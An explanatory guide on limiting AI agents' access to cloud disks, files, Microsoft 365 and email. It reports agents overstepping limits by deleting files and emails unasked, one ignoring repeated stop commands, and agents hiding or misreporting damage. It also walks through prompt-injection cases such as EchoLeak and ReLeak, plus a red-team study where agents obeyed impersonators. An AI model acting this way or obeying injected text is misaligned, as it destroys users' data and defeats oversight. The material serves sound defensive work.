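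AWS enforces the engineer's list. When the engineer starts the task, a program outside the agent requests temporary credentials with a session policy that names the disks on the list. A session policy can narrow a role's permissions but can't widen them. If the agent tries to delete any other disk, AWS blocks the request, whatever tool the agent uses. AWS limits the length of a session policy to a size that fits roughly two dozen disks, so a bigger clean-up takes several rounds.

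The engineer tries the clean-up role in the test account first, then uses it in production. These steps would not catch a mistake in the list. If the engineer includes a disk that holds someone's only backup but isn't labelled "keep", AWS will delete it.

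## Granting access to files and keeping deletions reversible

If the engineer lists the wrong disk, the damage depends on whether the company has another copy of its data. The same is true of files on laptops and shared drives, which usually have fewer controls. An agent with its user's rights can delete any file there that the user can.

### Why file work goes wrong without an attacker

An agent asked to clear a folder may also delete files outside it, because the folder can contain links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk, such as directory junctions in Windows. A clean-up program should remove the link and leave the files it leads to alone, but a script that an agent writes without checking for links may follow one and delete those files.

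People also redirect whole folders and forget about it. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's support forum, a user reported that Codex wiped about 240 GB from a second drive, where they had moved their Downloads, Documents and Videos folders to save space.

Cloud storage adds another risk. To save space, services such as OneDrive and iCloud can keep a file online and leave only a placeholder on the computer. An agent that copies the placeholder and deletes the original has not preserved the file's contents. Both commercial coding agents failed this way in Wang and colleagues' tests.

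Synced drives also copy deletions to every connected device. The investor Nick Davidov let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, remove temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder of family photos, according to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*. The agent used terminal commands, which bypass the Trash. iCloud had already synced the change, and Davidov had no separate backup. He recovered the photos only because iCloud Drive keeps deleted files for 30 days.

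### Three cases from autumn 2026

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account, in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't do that in place, so the agent wrote a new one that deleted the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions (links to other folders), and the new script followed them into the live project. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were from the old mirror.

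The project used Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files in a folder inside the project, but the script damaged that folder too. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy on a remote server, so there was nothing to restore from. Nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss, and TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* notes that the developer's Reddit post has since disappeared.

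William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. He recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service. If they had existed only on his computer, he would probably have lost them.

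An AI agent apparently did not cause the loss of the Swedish television season. On 14 October, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server, and that the agent deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but knew nothing about an AI agent. TV4 then investigated and found human error with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026).

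The finding comes from TV4 itself, but it is better evidence than unnamed sources. The original story still spread widely. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, gives TV4's explanation under the headline but then tells the AI version as fact. The mistake delayed the season because a backup failed. Editors can cut the season again from the raw footage, which survived, but the premiere has moved from November 2026 to 2027.

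### What 290 reports of file damage have in common

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from between February 2024 and March 2026 of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 describe incidents with confirmed harm, 49 describe exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

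Among the 207 incidents and exploits, agents overwrote or otherwise changed files in 44%, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Overwriting gets less press coverage than deletion, but some agents replaced working code with placeholder text or emptied files. A recycle bin can't restore the lost contents because the files themselves were never deleted.

In 42% of cases, the harm reached system files, personal files or secrets outside the project folder. Restricting an agent to that folder would therefore address a large part of the problem, but it wouldn't prevent the harm in the other 58% of cases, which occurred inside the folder where the agent was supposed to be working.

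Owners can't count on the agent to tell them when something goes wrong. In the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. Most users noticed at once, but 10% found out only later.

Among cases with a known outcome, 40% ended in permanent loss (23% total and 17% partial), and another 29% took substantial work to recover. These figures probably overstate how often losses are permanent, since few people complain publicly about a file they quickly restored.

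Prompt injection played a part in only 21 of the 290 reports. In 130, the model did the wrong thing unprompted, for instance by deleting files that the user wanted archived. One agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde. On Linux and macOS, an unquoted tilde means the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead.

### How often agents delete files nobody mentioned

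Unlike incident reports, a benchmark can measure how often agents fail. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of about 7,400 tasks for coding agents and measured how often agents acted outside a task's boundaries. In the file tasks, an agent had to delete a named file, find and delete a file that didn't belong in a folder, or move a piece of code into another file.

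In 8% to 24% of file tasks, agents running on two open-source runtimes, smolagents and OpenHands, deleted at least one file without being asked. They changed unrelated files in 1% to 21.5% of these tasks. GPT-5 had the highest deletion rate in smolagents, at 24%, and deleted files unasked in 16.5% of tasks in OpenHands. When the task was only to write code, agents made unrequested deletions in at most 0.5% of cases.

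The risk is therefore concentrated in clean-ups and reorganisations, and companies should focus their safeguards there. Wrongly identifying a file as the one that didn't belong would count as a violation here, and the cost agent makes a similar judgement about which storage is idle. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Do and colleagues also tried a remedy, CODE-KIT, which gives agents written guidelines and purpose-built tools. It reduced violations by an average of 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands. These averages cover all 11 kinds of violation in the benchmark, many of which don't involve deletion.

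### A working copy in a restricted folder

Coding agents come with some limits on file access, but the defaults differ a lot between products. The table shows the defaults that Zhong and colleagues found in six of them. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files a command can reach.

| Product | Writing inside the project | Files outside the project | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
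| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing | On, but can fall back to running without it |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, but can fall back to running without it |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | Optional |

The restrictions in the two middle columns apply only to the product's own tools for reading and editing files. An agent that can also run commands can often get around them, as happened in 77 of the 290 reports. Filters that block certain commands have the same gap here as in the cloud. The operating system therefore has to enforce the restrictions, through a sandbox or a separate account with few rights. Windows users should check that this works on their machines. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on Windows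 without WSL2, Microsoft's software for running Linux inside Windows.

Inside the restricted folder, the agent should work on a copy, and a person or another program should transfer the results to the original. The copy must not contain links back to the original. The developer who lost 48,218 files had asked only for changes to a copy.

If the agent needs to read the original files, the company can mount their folder read-only, so that the operating system blocks any change to it. A script that follows a junction into a read-only folder can't delete anything there. The agent can still read and leak the files, so the folder shouldn't contain passwords or keys.

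A sandbox that is too restrictive creates its own risk. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes blocked builds and tests, and that repeated offers to rerun a command without protection led people to turn the protection off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clear duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A better approach is to set up the folder so that routine work can run with protections on.

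### Holding changes back for review

Zhong and colleagues propose moving these protections into the file system. They built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent changes or deletes something, YoloFS stores the change separately and shows the agent the result as though the real files had changed. The real files stay unchanged until the user accepts the changes, and the agent can't accept them itself.

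YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and lists what the command changed. If an agent runs a command to rebuild a program and sees that it deleted a hundred documents, the agent can go back to the previous snapshot. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive locations.

In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but YoloFS still held them back so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but needed less input from the user with it.

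Eleven tasks is a small sample, and the last three depend on the user reading the list of changes carefully. YoloFS also covers only files on the agent's own machine. If the agent deletes a document in SharePoint, the request goes over the network and takes effect immediately. Users without YoloFS can get much the same protection, less conveniently, by having the agent work on a copy and reviewing a list of differences.

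### Versions, delayed deletion and backups

Version history is the main remedy for overwritten files. Git provides it for code, but Zhong and colleagues list several gaps. Git records only the files someone has told it to track, which usually excludes large files and files with secrets. An agent can also delete the history along with the files, unless a remote server holds a copy the agent can't rewrite. Some file systems can take snapshots of whole folders, but restoring one may also discard changes that other people have made since.

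Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Files deleted by command normally skip the recycle bin, so a company can give the agent a tool that moves files to a holding folder instead, and have a separate program empty the folder later. The delay should be longer than people need to notice that a file is missing. Railway now waits 48 hours, so the delay for a deletion on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday. A month is safer for files that people rarely open.

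Backups are for losses that other safeguards fail to prevent or undo, and they need to be stored where the agent can't access them. PocketOS kept its own backups on the same volume as its database, so one request made both unavailable. A synced folder isn't a backup, although the service may keep deleted files for a while, as Dropbox and iCloud did.

The backup system should collect files from the agent's machine under its own account. If the machine sends the files itself, it needs a credential for the backup store that the agent may find. The system should also keep several past backups, because a backup made after an agent has damaged a spreadsheet contains the damaged version.

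### Testing recovery

TV4's failed backup is a reminder that nobody knows whether a backup works until someone has restored from it. A useful test takes an hour or two:

1. Put copies of some real files in a test folder, and wait for the next backup.
2. Delete the folder the way the agent would, with the same tool and the same credential. Deleting it with the mouse tests only the recycle bin.
3. Try to delete the backup with the agent's credential. This should fail.
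4. Have the person who would handle a real loss restore the files to a new location, and time it.
5. Compare the number and size of the files with the originals, and open a few of them. Placeholders can have the right names and no contents.

The result gives an estimate of the work a deletion would cost:

hours lost = people affected × (hours since the last usable backup + hours needed to restore)

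Suppose six people at an accounting firm start work at 8:00 in a shared folder, which the firm backs up at 8:00, 12:00 and 16:00. At 14:30 an agent deletes the folder, and restoring it takes two hours. The last backup is 2.5 hours old, so the firm loses 6 × (2.5 + 2) = 27 hours of work. If the 12:00 backup is unreadable, the firm has to restore the 8:00 backup and loses 6 × (6.5 + 2) = 51 hours.

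With hourly backups, the last one would be from 14:00 and the loss would fall to 6 × (0.5 + 2) = 15 hours. Restoring would account for 12 of those hours, so even more frequent backups would help little, and the firm should work on restoring faster.

### The cost agent's SharePoint folder

The cost agent saves its Monday reports in a SharePoint folder that contains nothing else. It doesn't need the finance team's other documents, and the team agrees to keep them elsewhere. The agent saves each report directly through Microsoft 365, not through a synced folder on its own machine, so a stray command on that machine can't delete the archive.

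The agent's only tool for the folder creates a new file with the date in its name, and the program behind the tool rejects any name already in use. Permission to write in SharePoint usually includes permission to delete, so the credential the tool uses may allow more than the tool does. The company therefore turns on version history for the folder and doesn't let the agent change that setting. A backup system with its own account copies the folder every Monday after the report arrives.

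More frequent backups would be unnecessary here. The agent adds one file a week, and if that file disappears before the backup runs, the agent can produce the report again from the billing data. The cloud team keeps the engineer's list of disks to delete in its own folder, which the agent can't access, because a changed line in that list could cause the company to lose a disk.

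## Connecting an agent to Microsoft 365 and other business suites

The cost agent writes to a SharePoint folder that contains only its own reports. Most agents that companies connect to Microsoft 365 can access far more. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, answers an employee's questions under that employee's permissions, so it can search her mail, calendar, Teams chats and every document she is allowed to open. An agent in Salesforce, a suite for sales and customer service, can likewise search customer records such as contact details, complaints and deals in progress.

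An agent with this much access may show an employee something she was not meant to see, or a stranger's email may cause it to send company data outside the company.

### Old sharing becomes visible

Careless sharing often does little harm as long as nobody finds the files. Suppose a manager saved a draft list of redundancies in 2021 on a SharePoint site open to all staff. Any employee could have opened it since, but only if they knew where to look. If one of them now asks the assistant what the company plans for her office, it may quote the list. Microsoft 365 would not block this, because the assistant has stayed within her permissions.

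Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 people responsible for the suite at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 76% of the organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data. Only 43% of respondents said they had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing first. In 41% of the organisations, some SharePoint sites were open to all staff without restriction, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone".

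These figures come from Syskit, a vendor that benefits if companies worry about their permissions, but some of the answers still look worrying. While 83% of respondents said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, only 4% could give an auditor a complete access report within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. An hour is a demanding limit, but a company that needs days to list who can open its files is unlikely to do so before it connects each new agent.

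### How prompt injection works

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. But Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a language model receives the user's request and whatever the agent reads as one sequence of text, and can't reliably tell how much weight to give each part based on where it came from.

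Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant to summarise a job application and reply to the applicant. The CV contains an instruction, in text too faint for a person to notice, to include the company's salary bands in the reply. The model may ignore the instruction, or it may look up the salary file and add the figures. Models don't always respond the same way to the same input, so a model that ignored the instruction once may still follow it later.

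The victim may not have to open the message. Assistants such as Copilot search the user's files and mail, including unread messages, for passages that seem relevant to a question, then add them to the text the model processes. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way for outside text to gain the user's authority. The applicant has no access to the salary file, but the recruiter does, and the assistant works with the recruiter's permissions, so delegated access doesn't prevent this leak. Permission to read an inbox also exposes the assistant to any instructions strangers have sent, along with giving it access to data that needs protecting.

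People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer forbids. Willison warns that developers who mix them up tend to dismiss prompt injection as a source of embarrassing answers, when it can compromise their users' data.

### The lethal trifecta

Injected text is most dangerous when the agent can read private data and send it to outsiders. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft.

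External communication covers more than email. A web address can contain data, so an agent can leak information by loading an image from an attacker's server or by showing a link the user then clicks. A business suite usually supplies the whole trifecta of private data, untrusted content and external communication without any extra tools.

| Part of the suite | How outside text gets in | How data can get out |
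|---|---|---|
| Mail | Anyone who knows the address can write | Replies and forwarded messages |
| Calendar | Invitations from other organisations | Invitations to outside guests |
| Documents | Files from customers and suppliers | Sharing links |
| Chats | Guests and pasted text | Messages to guests, and links |
| Customer records | Web forms and support requests | Messages to customers |

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

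Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should not run unless a person or another reliable check approves its actions. An agent can have a different pair of properties in each session, because a new session starts with none of the text from the old one. It can sometimes switch pairs within a session too, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

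Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways.

| Property removed | What changes for the email assistant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy inputs | It processes email only from trusted senders | A trusted sender forwards a stranger's text, or loses control of an account |
| B, private data | It runs in a test environment with no real mail | It is of little use as an email assistant |
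| C, changes and external communication | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | It gives the user a false summary, or the person approves without reading |

The trifecta covers only data theft, but an injected instruction could also tell an agent to delete files. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, therefore welcomed Meta's inclusion of changes made by an agent in property C. He later objected, in a comment on the piece, that the rule treats the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with no private data to leak could still publish whatever a stranger wants if it reads strangers' web pages and can post from the company's public account.

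The Rule of Two also doesn't prevent mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database had access to a sensitive system and could change it, but founder Jer Crane mentions no outside text in his account, so the agent could have followed the rule and still deleted the database. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

In a business suite, the hardest part is deciding which content counts as untrustworthy. A colleague's email may quote a customer, and a file on an internal site may have come from a supplier. Under a strict definition, nearly everything in the suite counts, and an assistant with access to mail has property A almost by definition. The assistant also needs private data to be useful, so in most cases the company has to give up property C, or at least limit it tightly.

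### EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and ReLeak

In the best-known example, EchoLeak, one crafted email to an employee could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click anything in the email, but *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that Copilot retrieved the email only when the employee asked it for something.

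The attack could expose any data Copilot had gathered for the request, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. An automated summary in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists chat histories, OneDrive and SharePoint files, and Teams conversations. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) found that the attack got past several defences in turn, so having multiple defences does not guarantee that a product is safe.

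Microsoft completed its fix in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical but said customers did not need to act because it had fixed the problem on its own side. Microsoft also said that no attacker had accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

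Noma Security disclosed a similar flaw, ForcedLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce in September 2025. The outside text arrived through a web form that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. Salesforce stored it as an ordinary customer record, and when an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, the agent could send out other customer data. Salesforce restricted where data could go, but its list of trusted addresses included an expired domain, which the researchers bought. Salesforce has since secured the domain, and Agentforce now enforces a list of trusted addresses.

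*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published by the network security company Cato Networks on 3 December 2026, disclosed three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An unread email was again enough to trigger a leak (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Copilot could read the user's work emails, chats and files, and data could leave through an image address, code or a link to a saved file. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the environment where Copilot runs code, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Cato knows of no affected customers.

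In June 2026, The Next Web reported that other researchers had found SearchLeak, a vulnerability that could have exposed a user's emails, calendar entries and files through Copilot's search after one click on a genuine microsoft.com link.

### Newer models and filters

In Wang and colleagues' replications, current models resisted the older published attacks, including EchoLeak, fairly well. But developers can train a model to resist an attack once it is public, and attackers can write new ones. ReLeak worked on a leading commercial product until the autumn of 2026, so those tests are weak evidence that a model would resist a new attack.

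Vendors also sell filters that look for injected instructions. Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, and simple arithmetic supports him. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 emails, this is 64%, and for 100 it is more than 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one email will probably block a near copy. But an attacker who changes the text after each failure can do better than this.

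*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by 14 researchers including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested defences against attackers who adapt in this way. According to Willison, the researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Human attackers in an online competition with 500 participants defeated all 12. The paper is a year old and doesn't give a success rate for today's products, but it shows that a vendor's test with a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of security.

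A filter is still useful because it stops crude attempts with little effort. When deciding what the agent can access, the company should assume that some injected text will get through.

### Reviewing sharing before connecting the agent

The permission review comes first because an assistant can expose old files on its first day. The review should start with sites open to all staff, files shared with "Everyone" and content that has no owner. It should also cover former employees' files, which 35% of the organisations in Syskit's survey still left available to active users.

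A quick test is to sign in as an ordinary employee and search for words such as "salary", "redundancy" and "password". The assistant will be able to find at least as much. If the search turns up something that employee shouldn't see, the company should correct the sharing permissions. Microsoft lets administrators keep a site out of Copilot's search results, but staff can still open the files directly, so this is only a stopgap until someone fixes the permissions.

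### Limiting sites, mailboxes and connectors

An agent that acts as an application can access every mailbox or SharePoint site in the organisation if an administrator approves the broad version of a permission. Microsoft also offers narrower versions that cover only the sites or mailboxes an administrator selects. For example, an agent that answers questions about expenses needs only the finance policy site and perhaps one shared mailbox. For an assistant with delegated access, the user's own permissions set most of the limits, which is another reason to review those permissions first.

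A connector links an agent to another system, such as a customer database or a web service, and each new one may complete the trifecta. A connector that reads support requests brings in outside text, and one that posts to a website can send data out. Willison points out that a vendor can fix the leaks in its own product but can't protect customers who combine tools themselves. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, administrators can block connectors or sort them into groups so that no agent can use connectors from more than one group. They should set these rules before employees start building agents, because removing a connector later breaks whatever depends on it.

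In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten common mistakes in Copilot Studio. They include sharing an agent with the whole organisation, letting people use it without signing in, running it with its maker's credentials and letting it send email to recipients the model chooses. Microsoft sells a security product that detects these mistakes, so the list is vendor data too, but each mistake is easy to check for.

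An agent that runs on its maker's credentials creates a "confused deputy" problem, because anyone who can talk to the agent can use its maker's access through it. If a finance director builds one and shares it with the sales team, the agent can draw on the director's files to answer a salesperson's question. In Syskit's survey, 9% of organisations let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it, and only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access.

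### Labelling sensitive documents

Microsoft's sensitivity labels classify documents, for example as confidential. Data loss prevention rules can then restrict what people and agents do with them. When an agent with its own user account opens or shares content, Microsoft checks these labels and rules, along with any information barriers. These barriers keep groups, such as two competing deal teams, from sharing data.

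The protection is weaker for agents from other companies. Microsoft gives them the label but doesn't control what they do with the content. Administrators can block an agent that doesn't support the required controls, and should if it would otherwise have access to confidential files.

Labels also help only with documents that have them. That redundancy list from 2021 probably has no label, and a paragraph that someone copies from a labelled file into a chat may lose its protection. A company with many unlabelled documents could label its payroll, legal and personnel sites first and keep the agent away from unlabelled material of the same kind.

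### Blocking outgoing links and recipients

Willison observes that vendors have usually fixed published leaks by blocking the route that injected instructions used to send data to the attacker. A company that builds or configures an agent can block such routes before anyone finds a flaw. The agent's program can block external images, remove links to unknown sites and limit recipients to people inside the company or on an approved list. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the agent may open only web addresses that trusted sources returned, because an address it constructs itself could contain private data.

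Someone should check regularly that the company or its suppliers still control every address on an approved list. ForcedLeak relied on a domain that stayed on such a list after its owner let the registration lapse. An attacker can also send stolen data out through a broad entry, such as a public file-sharing service where anyone can open an account.

ReLeak is a reason to test these blocks as well. A company can ask the agent to send harmless text to an outside address the company owns and see whether anything arrives. This test can reveal a wrong setting but probably won't find flaws as unusual as those in ReLeak. Customers depend on Microsoft to find and fix such flaws in a finished product like Copilot.

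### Tracking where data came from

Blocking every outside recipient would make an email assistant nearly useless. Data-flow tracking is more selective, because it follows data from its source and restricts where it may go:

1. A program outside the model marks each item as the agent reads it, recording who wrote it and whether it is confidential.
2. Anything the agent produces from an item keeps that item's marks.
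3. Before each tool call, the program compares the marks with the destination.

In the recruiter's case, the salary file is marked as internal and the applicant's address is outside the company, so the program refuses to send a reply that draws on the file, however the sentence in the CV is worded. Surapani and colleagues propose that the program also check whether the content that prompted an action is allowed to prompt it. A request for the salary file that came from the CV would fail this check, even though the recruiter is allowed to open the file.

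The second step is difficult because a model combines everything it reads, so nobody can reliably tell which sentence led to which action. The simplest solution is to mark the whole session. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, once an agent has read outside text, the session counts as exposed until the system discards everything the model has read. Sub-agents inherit this status, and the agent can't clear it by requesting a new session.

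Parkinson and colleagues call this an approximation. It assumes that the agent's memory is also cleared when the session ends, and it can't track data that passes to an unrelated person or program. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, a flaw disclosed in August 2026 that let attackers plant text in Copilot's lasting memory. Microsoft has patched the flaw, but an agent with lasting memory can carry a stranger's text from one session into the next. Marking whole sessions also blocks legitimate work. After reading a customer's email, an assistant could not send that customer a quote based on an internal price list without someone's approval.

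CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published with colleagues in 2025, tracks individual pieces of data instead. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan, while a second model reads the outside text but can't call any tools. An ordinary program then carries out the plan and keeps the marks on each piece of data. An email can therefore affect what a summary contains but can't add a step to the plan. The design works less well when the user wants the agent to follow the instructions in an email, because the plan then depends on text the first model isn't allowed to read.

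Source tracking did well in Wang and colleagues' replications, but customers can't add it to a finished assistant. They can ask the vendor whether the assistant tracks sources and, if the answer is unclear, treat it as exposed to outside text.

### The cost agent under the Rule of Two

The cost agent has no mailbox or calendar, and it can't search Microsoft 365 beyond its own SharePoint site and Teams channel. Its two tasks must still satisfy the Rule of Two, and each does so differently.

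| Property | Weekly report and questions | Clean-up task |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy inputs | Yes, in storage labels, AWS responses and text that colleagues paste | Removed by the tool |
| B, sensitive systems or private data | Yes, cloud costs | Yes, production disks |
| C, changes and external communication | Limited to new reports and messages inside the company | Yes, deletes disks |

The weekly task may have property A, though this is easy to miss because the agent reads no email. Storage labels are free text, and a program may have copied a customer's name into one. A colleague may also paste part of a supplier's message into a question. The company therefore assumes that strangers' text can reach the model, and limits property C instead. The channel has no outside guests. The program that posts the summary adds the link to the new report itself and rejects any other web address.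 The program that saves the report removes links and outside images from it.

In the clean-up task, the agent has to delete disks, so the company removes property A. The storage tool now passes on only disk identifiers, sizes, dates and labels from a fixed list, such as "keep". The task also starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. The agent doesn't see Monday's report during the clean-up, because the report may repeat a label that an outsider wrote.

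## Letting an agent read and send messages

The cost agent posts in Teams every Monday, and colleagues can ask it questions there. It needs permission to read messages, take instructions from them, and send its own. Companies often grant all three permissions, though many jobs need only one or two. An agent that sorts complaints by topic has to read customers' emails, but it shouldn't follow instructions in them and doesn't need to reply.

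Employees may grant this access without telling anyone. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, notes that Microsoft 365 by default lets any employee give an app access to their own mailbox. He recommends a stricter setting, where employees can approve only low-risk permissions for apps from verified publishers and a named person decides on the rest.

An agent may also read messages when nobody has asked it anything. Heaton describes a test by NewCore, which sells access controls for agents. Over five days, two copies of xAI's assistant Grok Bot made 31 requests to employees' calendars, email and other systems while nobody was talking to them. NewCore held every request for the owner's approval, so the bots received no data. xAI said the requests came from a built-in feature, and on 12 November 2026 it added a setting that lets administrators turn the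 feature off.

### Strangers, names and sent messages

Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, and a chat channel may include guests from other companies. If an agent treats every incoming message as a request, any of these people can try to use its permissions. Many agents therefore have a gateway, a program that passes on messages only from approved accounts.

A gateway controls who can start the agent, but it doesn't stop prompt injection, because the agent still reads other people's text while it works. In an example Heaton cites, a user asked an assistant only to summarise their inbox. One of the emails was a phishing message with a hidden instruction for such assistants to add an urgent task to change a supplier's bank details.

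A display name doesn't prove who is asking. On many chat services, people can change their display name at any time, and a guest in Teams may have the same name as the finance manager. Each account has a fixed identifier, which a program can compare with a list of known accounts. A match shows which account sent the message, though someone may have stolen that account.

Messages are hard to take back. Outlook can recall an email only if the recipient is in the sender's organisation, and deleting a Teams post doesn't help if colleagues have already read it. Sending a salary list to the wrong person is therefore harder to undo than deleting a file that has a backup.

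### The OpenClaw email deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, let OpenClaw work through her email. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their mail, chat and files. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and a screenshot of the conversation. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox.

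1. Her real inbox was much larger, and the conversation grew too long for the model to process at once.
2. OpenClaw replaced the older part of the conversation with a shorter summary, a step called compaction.
3. The summary left out her instruction to wait.
4. The agent began deleting. One of its commands was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.
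5. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. She told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*.

Compaction is Yue's own explanation. Another user suspected that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already removed all the ones she could find but may have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Under either explanation, the agent had permission to delete emails, and its only instruction to wait was a sentence in the conversation.

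A rule in the mail system would have applied whether or not the model still had that sentence, because the mail service checks the agent's credential at every request. With a read-only credential, the agent could still have suggested emails to delete, but the service would have refused every deletion. Yue would then have had to delete the emails herself, or use a separate tool that deletes only the ones she selects.

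She could also have put the instruction in one of the files that OpenClaw adds to the model's input at every turn. This would probably have protected it from compaction, but the model could still have failed to follow it, and OpenClaw agents can edit those files. When Wang and colleagues tried repeating a rule, most of the harm remained.

The test inbox gave Yue false confidence because it was too small to trigger compaction. A trial should use a copy of a mailbox about as large as the real one.

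### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study led by Natalie Shapira of Northeastern University, used the same software. The researchers set up six OpenClaw agents, each with an owner, an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own isolated virtual machine. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any command on their machines and change their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

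The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. One researcher invented an urgent problem, and an agent gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number that the researchers had planted in an email. When someone asked for the whole email instead, the agent provided it, including the number.

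Display names also misled an agent. A researcher changed his Discord name to the owner's. In the channel where he had already been making suspicious requests, the agent noticed that his account's identifier was different and refused him. In a new private channel, the agent had no record of those requests and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and instruction files when he asked. Later, a researcher posing as the owner got the agent to email all its contacts a false accusation against a named man. Other participants were asking about the message within minutes.

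In another case, an agent saved a link to a set of rules that a non-owner could edit. The non-owner added new rules, and the agent followed them, removing people from the Discord server and sending emails without permission. Letting the agent read the document had in effect let whoever edited it give the agent instructions.

Agents resisted some attempts to misuse them. One agent recognised instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and refused to pass them on. Another refused to alter stored emails, although it was technically able to. An agent also declined to forge the sender of an email, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise.

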